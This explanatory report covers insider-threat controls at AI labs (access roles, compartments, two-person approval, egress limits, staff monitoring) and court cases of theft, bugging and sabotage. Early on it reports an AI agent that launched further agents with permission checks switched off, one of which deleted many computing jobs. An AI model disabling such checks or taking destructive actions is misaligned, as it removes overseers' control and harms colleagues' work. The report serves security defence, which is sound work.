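Companies usually apply least privilege by grouping permissions into roles and giving people the roles their jobs need. This fails when the roles are too broad. An engineer who needs one folder may get a role that opens a thousand, because it is the only one the manager knows about. OpenAI built a tool called AccessManager partly to address this. According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, an employee searches the tool for a resource, and a language model suggests a specific role that would open it. A person checks the suggestion, and some roles need several people's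 approval. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI now also uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions.

Access that expires counters privilege creep. If all access lapsed after 90 days and people renewed only what their jobs required, their old permissions would be gone within three months without anyone having to find them. Companies can use much shorter periods for dangerous access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that privileged cloud accounts require a fresh login every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session. Expiry stops working when people renew out of habit, as most will if they get a reminder every 90 days with a button that renews everything.

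Rules about people can also fail to cover the credentials that software uses. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password for programs. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. It is unclear whether this was the incident that Bloomberg reported the same month. An API key generally works for whoever holds it, so carefully chosen permissions for each contractor would not have helped.

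AI agents create a similar gap, since they often run with the permissions of the employee who started them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions caused the agent to launch more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake, but an agent working on one employee's jobs still shouldn't be able to delete everyone else's.

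### What slow approval costs

A hypothetical company has 4,000 staff and 200 projects. If everyone can open every project, there are 800,000 combinations of person and accessible project. If each person needs only five projects and can open only those, the number falls to 20,000, a cut of 97.5%.

Suppose each person makes two access requests a month and loses three hours of work on each. That is 3.75% of a 160-hour month. Across the company's 4,000 people, it adds up to 24,000 hours a month, the work of 150 full-time people. If each request takes half an hour instead, the loss falls to 0.6%, or 25 people. The company could hire a team to handle the requests and still save time overall, because 8,000 requests a month at 15 minutes each would take about 13 people, far fewer than the 125 saved.

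Faster approvals also let the company set shorter expiry periods. If access to all five projects lapses every 30 days, each person has to make five requests a month to keep working.

| Requests per person per month | Time lost at three hours each | Time lost at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 1.6% |

Staff will probably tolerate a control that takes an hour of their time each month. If it takes most of two days, they will look for ways around it. They will request extra access in case they need it later, or get a colleague to paste the document into a chat. The company's records will still show 20,000 pairs, but many more people will have seen the material. To keep approval fast but meaningful, the company can automatically grant routine requests, such as those from someone whose team already works on the project, and have people examine the rest.

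### Compartments and OpenAI's "tents"

Compartmentalization covers conversations and documents as well as files. In the scheme by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a company at SL2 compartmentalizes informally, by sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At SL3 it defines its compartments in writing, gives them code names, and lists the members of each. Members sign a separate nondisclosure agreement, and the login system enforces the list. At SL4 the operating system blocks even a compartment's privileged users from accessing other compartments. At SL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

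Limiting access makes leaks less likely because fewer people can read the material. If each reader had a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year (an illustrative figure), cutting the number of readers from 5,300 to 100 would lower the yearly chance of a leak from 41% to 1%. A foreign agent who got hired would also learn about one area of research rather than all of them.

A Financial Times report in July 2025 made public OpenAI's version, which the company calls "tenting". OpenAI used it while developing its o1 model, keeping code, data and conversations separate between teams, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the system.

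That complaint suggests the tents were too large as well as too strict. If a researcher has to join a whole project to get one result, the company must either block useful work or reveal far more than necessary. Smaller compartments would fix this, but they need more access lists and more approvals, which makes fast approval even more important. Some people also need access to several compartments, however small those are. An engineer who maintains the training cluster may need to work on every project that runs there, and executives have to compare projects before deciding which ones get more computing power.

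### Two-party authorization

Anthropic described its controls on access to model weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period. OpenAI has also said several people must approve access to unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

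A hacker who takes over one account can't get the weights this way without also fooling the approver. A dishonest employee has to recruit a colleague or lie to one, and the lie leaves a record. The control also makes monitoring easier, because security staff can focus on the few people who have access at any given time.

Two-person approval depends on how carefully the second person checks each request. Someone who has approved 200 honest requests from the same teammate will probably not look hard at the next one. The approver may also be unable to see what happens afterward, so an employee with a real reason to open the weights can misuse them during the approved period. Anthropic uses this control to support a security standard that does not cover insiders who can request such access. A stricter version would have the second person approve a specific action, such as copying a named file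 to a named server.

Two-party approval is already common for code changes, and it is the main protection against sabotage. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive repositories, assigns critical parts to named teams, and uses cryptographic signatures to tie each change to its author. It uses Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers aren't slowed down. Review is better at catching mistakes than deliberate sabotage, though, because a competent saboteur would disguise the change as an ordinary improvement and make its flaw look like an ordinary bug.

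Every exception to these controls is a possible way around them. In 2025, Anthropic said it still needed to reduce "exceptions and bypasses." *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on weights, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them. The redactions are reasonable because publishing the gaps would help attackers, but they prevent outsiders from judging how completely the controls work.

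### Limits on outbound data

A company can restrict where its systems send data or how much they send. According to Maginative, OpenAI restricts destinations with a "deny-by-default" policy, under which internal systems can't connect to outside networks without explicit approval. This stops an employee from uploading files to an unapproved website, but it is less useful if the company has approved a cloud storage service where the employee also has an account. Anthropic addresses that problem with a separate control that prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its own perimeter.

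Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems, through what it calls egress bandwidth controls. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice and block it.

A limit this low is possible because users receive text, which is much smaller than the weights. A 1,000-word answer is about six kilobytes, so two terabytes would hold more than 300 million answers. But a very popular service might send that much in days, so its total traffic could hide a theft. The company therefore needs separate limits for each server, and has to watch for someone sending a small piece of the weights from each of many servers. A thief could also compress the weights first.

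None of this does much to protect algorithmic secrets. A two-page description of a training method might take up 10 kilobytes, which the same 10-megabit connection would send in under a hundredth of a second. Stretching that to 18 days would mean limiting the connection to about one character every two and a half minutes, and nobody could work. The thief could also memorize the method. A 10-gigabyte code repository would take a little over two hours to send, so a volume limit might catch someone taking all the code but not someone taking only the most important file.

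Anthropic called its bandwidth controls preliminary when it introduced them in 2025. It expected to lower the limits until copying the weights undetected became very difficult. It also said that building the controls had already forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems.

The strictest outbound limit is an isolated, or "air-gapped", network with no outside connection. OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology on offline computers, according to Maginative. In *Previous goals*, Anthropic said it set out to learn how much productivity it would lose by running its main work under extreme security. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It hasn't published the productivity loss, the figure other companies would most need.

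### Office zones

Companies divide their offices into zones and admit only the people who work in them, because network controls can't protect a whiteboard or a conversation. OpenAI requires fingerprint scans to enter some areas, and the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that it also has "tented spaces" and turnstiles. It puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to Constantin's summary of that report. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The Financial Times cited a person familiar with each company's plans, which is decent evidence that the zones exist but little evidence of how strictly the companies enforce them.

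Meta's rule for senior vice-presidents is good. Senior people tend to accumulate access because nobody wants to refuse them, though many don't need the technical details.

Locked zones are especially useful in a company full of recent hires, where few people can tell who belongs near a particular desk, because the locks keep out anyone without access. Turnstiles also prevent the common lapse of politely holding a door open for a stranger.

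A zone does not stop its members from photographing a screen or discussing their work elsewhere. It also loses much of its value if they join the same meetings by video from home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting windows against surveillance from SL3. At SL4 they add soundproofed rooms and searches of people leaving, and allow remote work only from approved places. At SL5 they rule out remote work on the protected secrets and call for living quarters on site. Many researchers with offers from other companies would presumably leave rather than accept that.

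### The researchers' objection

Many researchers dislike compartments because they hide errors and cause teams to repeat one another's failed experiments. Compartments also make it harder to combine ideas from several areas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say AI researchers often need to do. When a training run fails, for example, a data specialist and a hardware specialist may each know half the reason, and neither will work out the full reason if they can't share what they know.

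A company can reduce duplicated work by keeping an internal index that lists each experiment's topic, whether it worked and whom to ask, while restricting the details. The index needs protection too, since a list of failures would save a rival a lot of time. The company can catch some errors by clearing a few reviewers from outside each project, preferably people whose careers don't depend on its success. It can also lift the restrictions on a project once the secret has lost its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give a company an advantage for only weeks.

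Companies can also decide that some sensitive information is worth sharing with employees. Anthropic gives all its full-time employees the unredacted version of its safety roadmap and removes details about its current protections from the public version. It uses the roadmap to get many departments to work toward the same goals, but sharing the full version also lets any insider who wants to get around the defenses read about plans for improving them.

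These answers deal better with duplicated work than with missed discoveries, because researchers can't request access to ideas they don't know exist and an index can't list connections that no one has made. There is little public evidence on how much research is lost this way, so executives who care most about speed can easily assume the loss is large. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. That argument is weakest for weights, since few researchers need to copy them. It is much stronger for research notes, so a company should probably compartmentalize only the few methods that would still be valuable to a rival a year later.

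## What companies missed in cases of theft, alleged bugging and sabotage

In the best-documented insider cases, the companies had access limits, cameras and monitoring software. The insiders still got further than they should have, usually because nobody combined the information the company already had.

Most of the detail comes from court records, which cover only people who were caught. Prosecutors also choose, in hindsight, the events that look incriminating and leave out the many employees who did similar things innocently, so a signal that looks obvious in an indictment may have been one of thousands at the time.

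### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software for its AI data centers and had access to confidential information about them. Three years later he started copying that information, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets.

The timeline below draws on two US Department of Justice announcements. *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarizes the original 2024 indictment, and *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026) summarizes the trial evidence. Details that appear only in the indictment, such as the badge scans, are allegations. The last column is an inference about where each event could have been visible.

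| Date | Event | Where it could have been visible |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account | Google's network logs |
| June 13, 2022 | The head of a Chinese start-up emails Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer | Ding's email |
| October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023 | Ding stays in China and meets investors for the start-up | Badge records, login locations |
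| May 2, 2023 | The main series of uploads ends, after more than 500 files | Google's network logs |
| By May 30, 2023 | Ding is running his own AI company in China | Chinese business contacts |
| November 24, 2023 | Ding presents his company at an investor conference in Beijing | The conference |
| December 2023 | A colleague scans Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding is in China | Badge records, entrance cameras |
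| December 2023 | Ding downloads the stolen files to his own computer, less than two weeks before resigning | Ding's personal account |

Ding's main uploads lasted 346 days, so 500 files works out to about ten a week. He uploaded periodically, so some weeks must have been busier, but an alarm for bulk copying could easily have missed him. The trial evidence put the total at more than 2,000 pages, which were valuable even without model weights because they described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that help connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

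Google had data-loss prevention software that monitored and logged certain data transfers, according to the original US indictment from March 2024. Ding allegedly avoided detection by converting the material into a different kind of file before uploading it. Software that recognizes a protected document can miss the same text in a new file. Limits on where data could go would probably have helped less than usual, because Ding uploaded to Google's own cloud service.

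Google became alarmed only after Ding allegedly uploaded more files in December 2023, according to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*. That was about 18 months after the first upload. According to the indictment, Ding told a Google investigator on December 8 that he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned about the Beijing conference, suspended his network access and searched his past activity, which revealed the year of uploads. Investigators also discovered the badge scans.

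Google's mistake was to accept that Ding had been careless before checking his earlier activity. Asking for a signed statement is a reasonable response to a careless employee, and most people who save work files probably are careless. But the logs Google used to catch Ding on December 29 already existed on December 8. Judging by the trial evidence and his resignation date, he moved the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer between those dates. Blocking his work account wouldn't have prevented this, because the files were already outside Google's network, but Google could have called the police three weeks earlier.

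The badge scans gave Google false reassurance. A badge reader records where a card is, but Google's managers would have taken the scans as evidence of where Ding was. Footage from the entrance cameras could have corrected the mistake, but nobody had a reason to compare it with the badge records. A company can automate some of this checking by flagging anyone who badges into a California office and logs in from China on the same day. That would also flag people whose home internet traffic passes through another country, so someone would still have to review each alert.

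Google didn't know about Ding's outside work, but investors had been told that he was the first start-up's chief technology officer and owned 20% of it. He later told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and a document about his own company included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." A conflict-of-interest form would have caught this only if Ding had filled it in honestly. Searching for every employee's side businesses would be intrusive and would mostly turn up hobbies. But such a search is sensible once someone is under investigation for moving files, and here it might have changed how the investigator judged Ding's explanation.

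The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stand, and each carries a maximum of ten years in prison. The court had scheduled sentencing for September 1. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing. The United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him the same month (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

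In the ruling, the judge described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still copied files for nearly a year at a company with Google's resources, so a trained agent could presumably do better. Like most of the known insiders in Martin and Mercer's account, he turned against the company after joining it, and the job offer arrived three years after Google hired him.

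### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, faces one federal charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. No court has ruled on whether he did it.

OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025. He had degrees from MIT and Berkeley, had worked at Meta for five years, and had been a permanent US resident since 2020. A standard background check would probably have found nothing wrong with that record.

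Prosecutors say cameras showed Alfozan near an executive conference room about half a dozen times in September 2026, although he had no authority to use it (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Starting on about September 24, he allegedly used his spouse's account to ask a chatbot about recording devices. He also allegedly asked a workplace productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he installed the device behind the room's television on about September 28.

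OpenAI found the recorder two days later. Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) credits a specialist team that sweeps rooms for bugs. This part of the program worked, though luck may have helped. If someone plants a device at a random time, it stays in place for an average of three and a half days with weekly sweeps and about two weeks with monthly ones. Sweeps can also find a device before anyone suspects a particular person.

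The earlier signals apparently didn't prompt the search. Each one was weak, since people walk past conference rooms and look up calendars all the time, but together they would have been much stronger. Suppose that in a given week at a hypothetical company of 4,500 employees, 2% ask a tool where executives are meeting and 2% hang around the executive rooms without an invitation. Each group would have 90 people, and if the two behaviors were unrelated, fewer than two people would be in both. In practice the overlap would be larger, because assistants and technicians do both for their jobs, but someone could still check those names in an afternoon. To find them, the company would have to track what all 4,500 employees ask the tool and where they walk.

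The conference room itself had no camera. That is defensible, because a spy could hack a camera in a room where executives discuss secrets. A camera facing the door would have avoided this problem. A lock that admitted only people with a meeting there would have been even better, because a rule about who may enter does little if the door opens for everyone.

After the discovery, OpenAI contacted the FBI, used its own AI models to study the device and identified Alfozan as the person who planted it. It also put a camera in the room, which recorded him entering and looking behind the television on about October 5, according to the FBI. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag in another room with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him.

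Forlini calls the October 5 visit a "continued breakdown in security". That is fair if OpenAI meant to keep the employee out and failed. But OpenAI told Forlini that it had coordinated the timing of the employee's dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. It also said that at some point before October 9 it had restricted his access to systems and parts of the office, placed him on leave and taken his equipment. Investigators may have wanted to see who came back for the recorder. It was already gone, so letting him into the room carried little risk, and the footage is strong evidence. The second recorder makes letting him in look riskier, because he could have planted it in a room that nobody was watching.

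OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover conversations, which the alleged bug was meant to record. Executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments in the room. OpenAI determined that the recorder's contents were encrypted, and as of mid-October neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak, according to Forlini.

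In a memo arguing for Alfozan's detention, prosecutors said he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a Saudi AI initiative, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The contact asked when Alfozan would leave OpenAI, and he allegedly replied that he would wait until his stock vested. Investigators found a note called "Riyadh tasks", which included finding an apartment. Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for October 12, at the start of his parental leave. After his arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly paid for Alfozan's family to fly out.

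OpenAI could see almost none of this. It had no legitimate reason to read an employee's WhatsApp messages, and a parental leave request is not grounds for suspicion. A rule requiring staff in sensitive roles to report foreign job offers might have led to an earlier conversation, but it would also produce many reports, because AI engineers get job offers constantly.

The contacts don't establish that Alfozan was working for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors haven't charged him with that or with stealing trade secrets. In an older case, by contrast, prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of acting as illegal Saudi agents (the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*). Senior officials have nevertheless presented Alfozan's arrest as part of a defense against foreign threats.

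The defense disputes what the travel plans mean. Alfozan's lawyers said that 96 of the 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021, or 70%, were one-way, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). They also submitted 46 letters of support. If Alfozan buys one-way tickets 70% of the time anyway, a one-way ticket can multiply the odds that he was fleeing by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. That would raise an initial estimate of 10% to no more than about 14%. But this argument groups all his flights together, and people may book a business trip and a family move abroad quite differently.

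On October 19, Judge Alex Tse sided with prosecutors and ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that he wouldn't appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November, the defense asked again for his release, saying prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the request assumed, without support, that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. On November 24, Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

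### The charges over Google's Tensor chip

A third case involves relatives who worked at different companies. In February 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that two sisters, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, stole trade secrets about Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones. The 14 counts cover conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and destruction of evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026).

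The Tensor indictment describes three people acting together, whereas Ding allegedly needed a colleague's help only to hide his absence. Samaneh Ghandali was a hardware engineer at Google and her sister was an intern there, before both moved to another technology company. The third, Khosravi, applied to Google several times and was never hired, but if the charges are true, he still got access to its secrets. Google could monitor its own systems and staff, but it had no logs of what a relative did or what happened at an employee's next company.

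Family ties are a poor basis for suspicion, since many engineers are married to engineers at rival companies. An investigator who finds that files have left the company should still ask who else could have received them, but only after preserving the records, because prosecutors say evidence disappeared in this case.

### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for what it called malicious interference with model training in a research project. The company said that its commercial models and services were unaffected, and that online rumors of interference with 8,000 chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

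ByteDance published little about how it detected the interference. More detail would be useful because this kind of sabotage is hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. Training runs fail for many reasons, such as broken chips and coding mistakes, and a team that sees one fail will look for a bug first.

Counting failures is a slow way to catch a saboteur. Suppose 20% of a team's runs normally fail, and a saboteur raises that to 30%. After 64 runs, the team would see about 19 failures instead of the expected 13. Luck alone produces a result that bad about one time in 25, so the team might still blame luck. At ten runs a week, those 64 runs would take more than six weeks. It's faster to rerun a failed job on clean machines, using only code that a second person has reviewed. If it works there, something in the original environment was wrong, and the change records may show who changed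 it.

The case also shows that access to shared training systems matters more than seniority. Managers may not see interns as a serious risk because they are temporary and junior. But an intern who can change the systems that other people's training jobs run on can damage their work as badly as a senior engineer could.

### Detection gaps

The table covers the Google and OpenAI cases. It omits Google's Tensor case and the ByteDance case because too little is public about what the companies saw. Searching one person's past activity as soon as there is a concrete reason to do so is probably the cheapest of these fixes, because the company already has the records. Linking weak signals across the whole workforce is the most intrusive and would produce the most false alarms.

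| Gap | What happened | What might have narrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked signals | Google's badge records placed Ding in California while its cameras could show a colleague using his badge. OpenAI's corridor cameras allegedly recorded Alfozan near the executive room in the same month that he asked a workplace tool about executives' meetings. | Compare badge, camera, login and search records once one of them looks odd |
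| Slow response | Google questioned Ding on December 8, 2023, but suspended his access on December 29. OpenAI found the recorder on September 30, 2026, and Alfozan allegedly entered the room again on October 5. | Search past activity before the first interview, and agree with police in advance on how to contain a suspect |
| Physical blind spots | OpenAI's conference room had no camera, and Alfozan allegedly got in without authority. Google's badge readers couldn't tell who was holding a card. | Put cameras at doors, connect locks to meeting lists and sweep often |
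| Undeclared outside work | Ding ran a company in China while working for Google. Alfozan allegedly discussed joining a Saudi AI initiative, though prosecutors haven't said that he worked for it. | Require staff to declare outside roles, and check public sources when an investigation starts |

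## Monitoring staff and investigating alerts

Google had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads for more than a year before anyone searched them. Companies monitor staff partly to shorten that delay. But most activity that monitoring software flags is innocent, so a company also needs a quick and fair way to tell which alerts matter.

### From a log entry to an outcome

Most systems that staff use can log who did what and when. Laptops record which files someone copied, code-hosting systems record who read or changed a repository, and badge readers record which card opened which door. HR records add each person's role, team and last day. The company first has to link these records, because the same employee may appear as a card number in one system and a username in another. Security staff need to know when someone changes teams or resigns, but not when someone takes medical leave.

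Suppose an engineer copies 300 files to a company laptop from a project they left six weeks ago. Monitoring software could flag this in two ways. A rule triggers an alert when a condition set in advance is met, such as someone copying more than 100 files from a project they aren't assigned to. Behavioral analytics scores how unusual the copying is for this engineer or role. Rules are easy to explain to an employee or a judge, but they catch only what their author thought of. Analytics can catch behavior no one anticipated, though an analyst may struggle to explain a high score.

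The alert goes to an analyst for triage, a quick check for an innocent explanation. The engineer may be handing over old work, or a backup program may have copied the files. Most alerts should end here, with a short note so that nobody investigates the same thing again.

If the analyst finds no explanation, security opens a case with HR and the company's lawyers. OpenAI seems to organize the work in much this way. Its job ad *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* asks the engineer to supply evidence and technical expertise to investigations with HR and legal. The team should write down what it suspects and which records it will search, so that an inquiry into 300 files doesn't expand into reading someone's private messages. It should also tell as few people as possible, because a rumor can ruin an innocent person's reputation.

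Next, before the interview, the team should preserve the relevant logs and search the engineer's earlier activity. Google didn't do this before interviewing Ding. If a company deletes logs after 90 days, the search would cover only the last quarter of a theft that took a year.

Before revealing the evidence in the interview, the investigator should ask what the engineer was working on. The engineer may have an innocent explanation that nobody had considered, or may give a false one that the records contradict. If this engineer says a former teammate wanted help with a bug, the investigator can ask the teammate and check whether the files relate to that bug.

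If the engineer's explanation is true, the company closes the case, tells the engineer so, and removes the old permission that allowed the copying. If the engineer was careless, the company also deletes the copies and explains the rule. If the explanation is false, it suspends the engineer's access while the lawyers decide whether to go to the police.

Investigators should also report the result to whoever writes the detection rules. OpenAI's ad asks for someone to "measure, and tune detection rules", which requires counting how many of each rule's alerts were right. If a rule has produced 200 alerts and none pointed to a real problem, it probably needs narrowing. But real thefts are so rare that even a good rule might go years without catching one, so a company should test its rules by having security staff act out a theft with permission.

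### Why most alerts are false

Malicious insiders are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. For example, a company might have 5,000 staff, five of them malicious, and a detector that each year catches 90% of the malicious staff and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it would flag 4.5 malicious people and about 50 innocent ones a year, so only about 8% of the people it flags would be malicious.

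A false-positive rate means little without a time period. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff every month, it produces about 600 false alerts a year, and fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. A rate per event can mislead even more. If each of the 5,000 people generates 1,000 log entries a day, a detector that wrongly flags one entry in 100,000 produces 50 false alerts a day.

Investigating 600 false alerts at four hours each would take 2,400 hours, more than a full-time investigator works in a year. A company that treated every alert as an accusation would also make more than 130 false accusations for each malicious person it caught.

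Combining signals can sharply reduce this number. Suppose one detector flags unusual copying and another, equally accurate, flags repeated attempts to open off-limits projects. The company investigates only people whom both detectors flag within the year.

| Detector | Malicious people flagged | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, wrongly flags 1% a year | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
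| One signal, wrongly flags 1% a month | 4.5 | 600 | under 1% |
| Two independent signals, 1% a year each | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Two overlapping signals, 1% a year each | 4.05 | 15 | 21% |

Before any alert, the odds that a given employee is malicious are 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999. The first detector flags 90% of malicious employees and 1% of innocent ones, so its alert multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 11. A second, independent alert multiplies them by 90 again, to about 8 to 1.

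Real signals are seldom independent. A person who joins a new project, for example, copies many files and also runs into locked folders. The last row of the table assumes that 30% of the innocent people flagged by the first detector also trip the second, which removes most of the benefit of requiring both signals. Signals from unrelated systems, such as badge readers and code repositories, probably overlap less than two signals from the same log. Requiring both signals also misses some malicious people whom a single signal would have caught, so a company should still act on a single alert when it concerns something as valuable as model weights.

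### Why growth weakens behavioral analytics

Behavioral analytics needs a baseline, a record of what is normal for a person. If a company's headcount doubles steadily over a year and nobody leaves, at any time about 16% of its staff have been there for less than three months. Software that needs three months of history has no baseline for them.

Role changes affect even more people. If everyone changes projects every six months, half the staff are less than three months into their current project, and their old baseline reflects work they no longer do. If roles change monthly, as they can in a very fast-growing company, the software's baselines are always out of date.

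Comparing employees' activity with that of their colleagues helps when many of them do similar work, as accountants do. It works badly for researchers. The only person preparing data for a new training run will look unusual, and may have good reason to copy several terabytes from one company cluster to another. An alert based only on the amount of data copied would go off whenever someone did this work.

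A company can reduce false alerts by feeding team changes from HR into the monitoring software, so that it allows for new activity when someone moves. This is better than making the software less sensitive for new staff, which would loosen monitoring of the people the company knows least. The company can also rely more on rules about what it is protecting. For example, an alert whenever someone opens model weights without an approved request requires no baseline, so it works from an employee's first day.

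### The decoy at Rippling

A decoy, such as a chat channel that nobody uses, also works on the first day. No employee has a reason to open it, so anyone who does needs to explain why. Rippling, a fast-growing company that sells HR and payroll software, used one in 2025 to test whether its rival Deel had a spy on Rippling's staff.

The suspect was Keith O'Brien, whom Rippling had hired in June 2023 to manage payroll compliance from Dublin. Rippling logs every search, message and channel view on Slack. According to its complaint, quoted in The Tech Sales Newsletter's *Corporate espionage is a “growth hack”*, O'Brien rarely viewed channels he hadn't joined until November 2024, when the number rose sharply. He also began searching for "deel" about 23 times a day, and by March he had viewed a channel of sales quotes more than 400 times.

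This should have been an easy case for behavioral analytics, since O'Brien had 16 months of history and his activity changed abruptly while his job stayed the same. A rule that combined search logs with HR records might also have worked, because a payroll manager has little reason to search repeatedly for a rival's name, though a salesperson might.

Still, the searches continued for about four months, and accounts differ on how Rippling noticed. Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy* (2025) credits its security team with detecting the unusual activity. Yona's *Lawsuit Over Corporate Espionage Sounds Like a Raw 'Deel'* gives a less flattering account, based on the lawsuit. In February 2025, a reporter who had some of Rippling's Slack messages contacted the company, which then checked who had been searching for the words in them. The complaint supports this account,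 since it says the spy first revealed himself when Deel faced damaging press. O'Brien allegedly also searched 15 times for the name of a reporter at The Information who was writing about the two companies. Rippling therefore seems to have identified a suspect quickly once someone checked the logs, but the logs probably didn't prompt the investigation.

Rippling then sent a letter to Deel's chairman, its head of US legal and its outside lawyer. The letter mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implied that it contained posts that would embarrass Deel. The channel was empty, and only Rippling's investigators and the letter's three recipients knew about it. Rippling alleges that within hours, O'Brien searched for the channel for the first time.

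If that account is accurate, the search is much stronger evidence of spying than thousands of searches for "deel", because an innocent employee had almost no chance of typing that name that day. It is weaker evidence of who directed the spying. Rippling said it had proved that Deel's top executives or lawyers were running the operation, but a recipient of the letter could have forwarded it to someone else. The choice of decoy also matters, because a file called "executive salaries" would mostly catch people who were curious about salaries.

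*The alleged Deel spy just admitted to passing along company secrets* (Morse, 2025) reports that O'Brien swore in an April 2025 affidavit that Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, had recruited him to spy, and that he received $6,000 in November 2024 and further payments each month. Deel told HR Dive that it denied "all legal wrongdoing". It has since argued that Rippling pressured O'Brien into telling a false story and that he was really a whistleblower, which Rippling denies. According to Rippling's hostile summary, *Facing sanctions for obstructing court orders, Deel finally unveils a defense*, Deel admits the first payment but describes it as help with living expenses.

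No court has decided whether Deel ran a spy. Bloomberg Law's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco said Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret claims could proceed. On September 25, Breyer refused to block O'Brien's testimony and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, according to *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests, partly by invoking his right not to incriminate himself.

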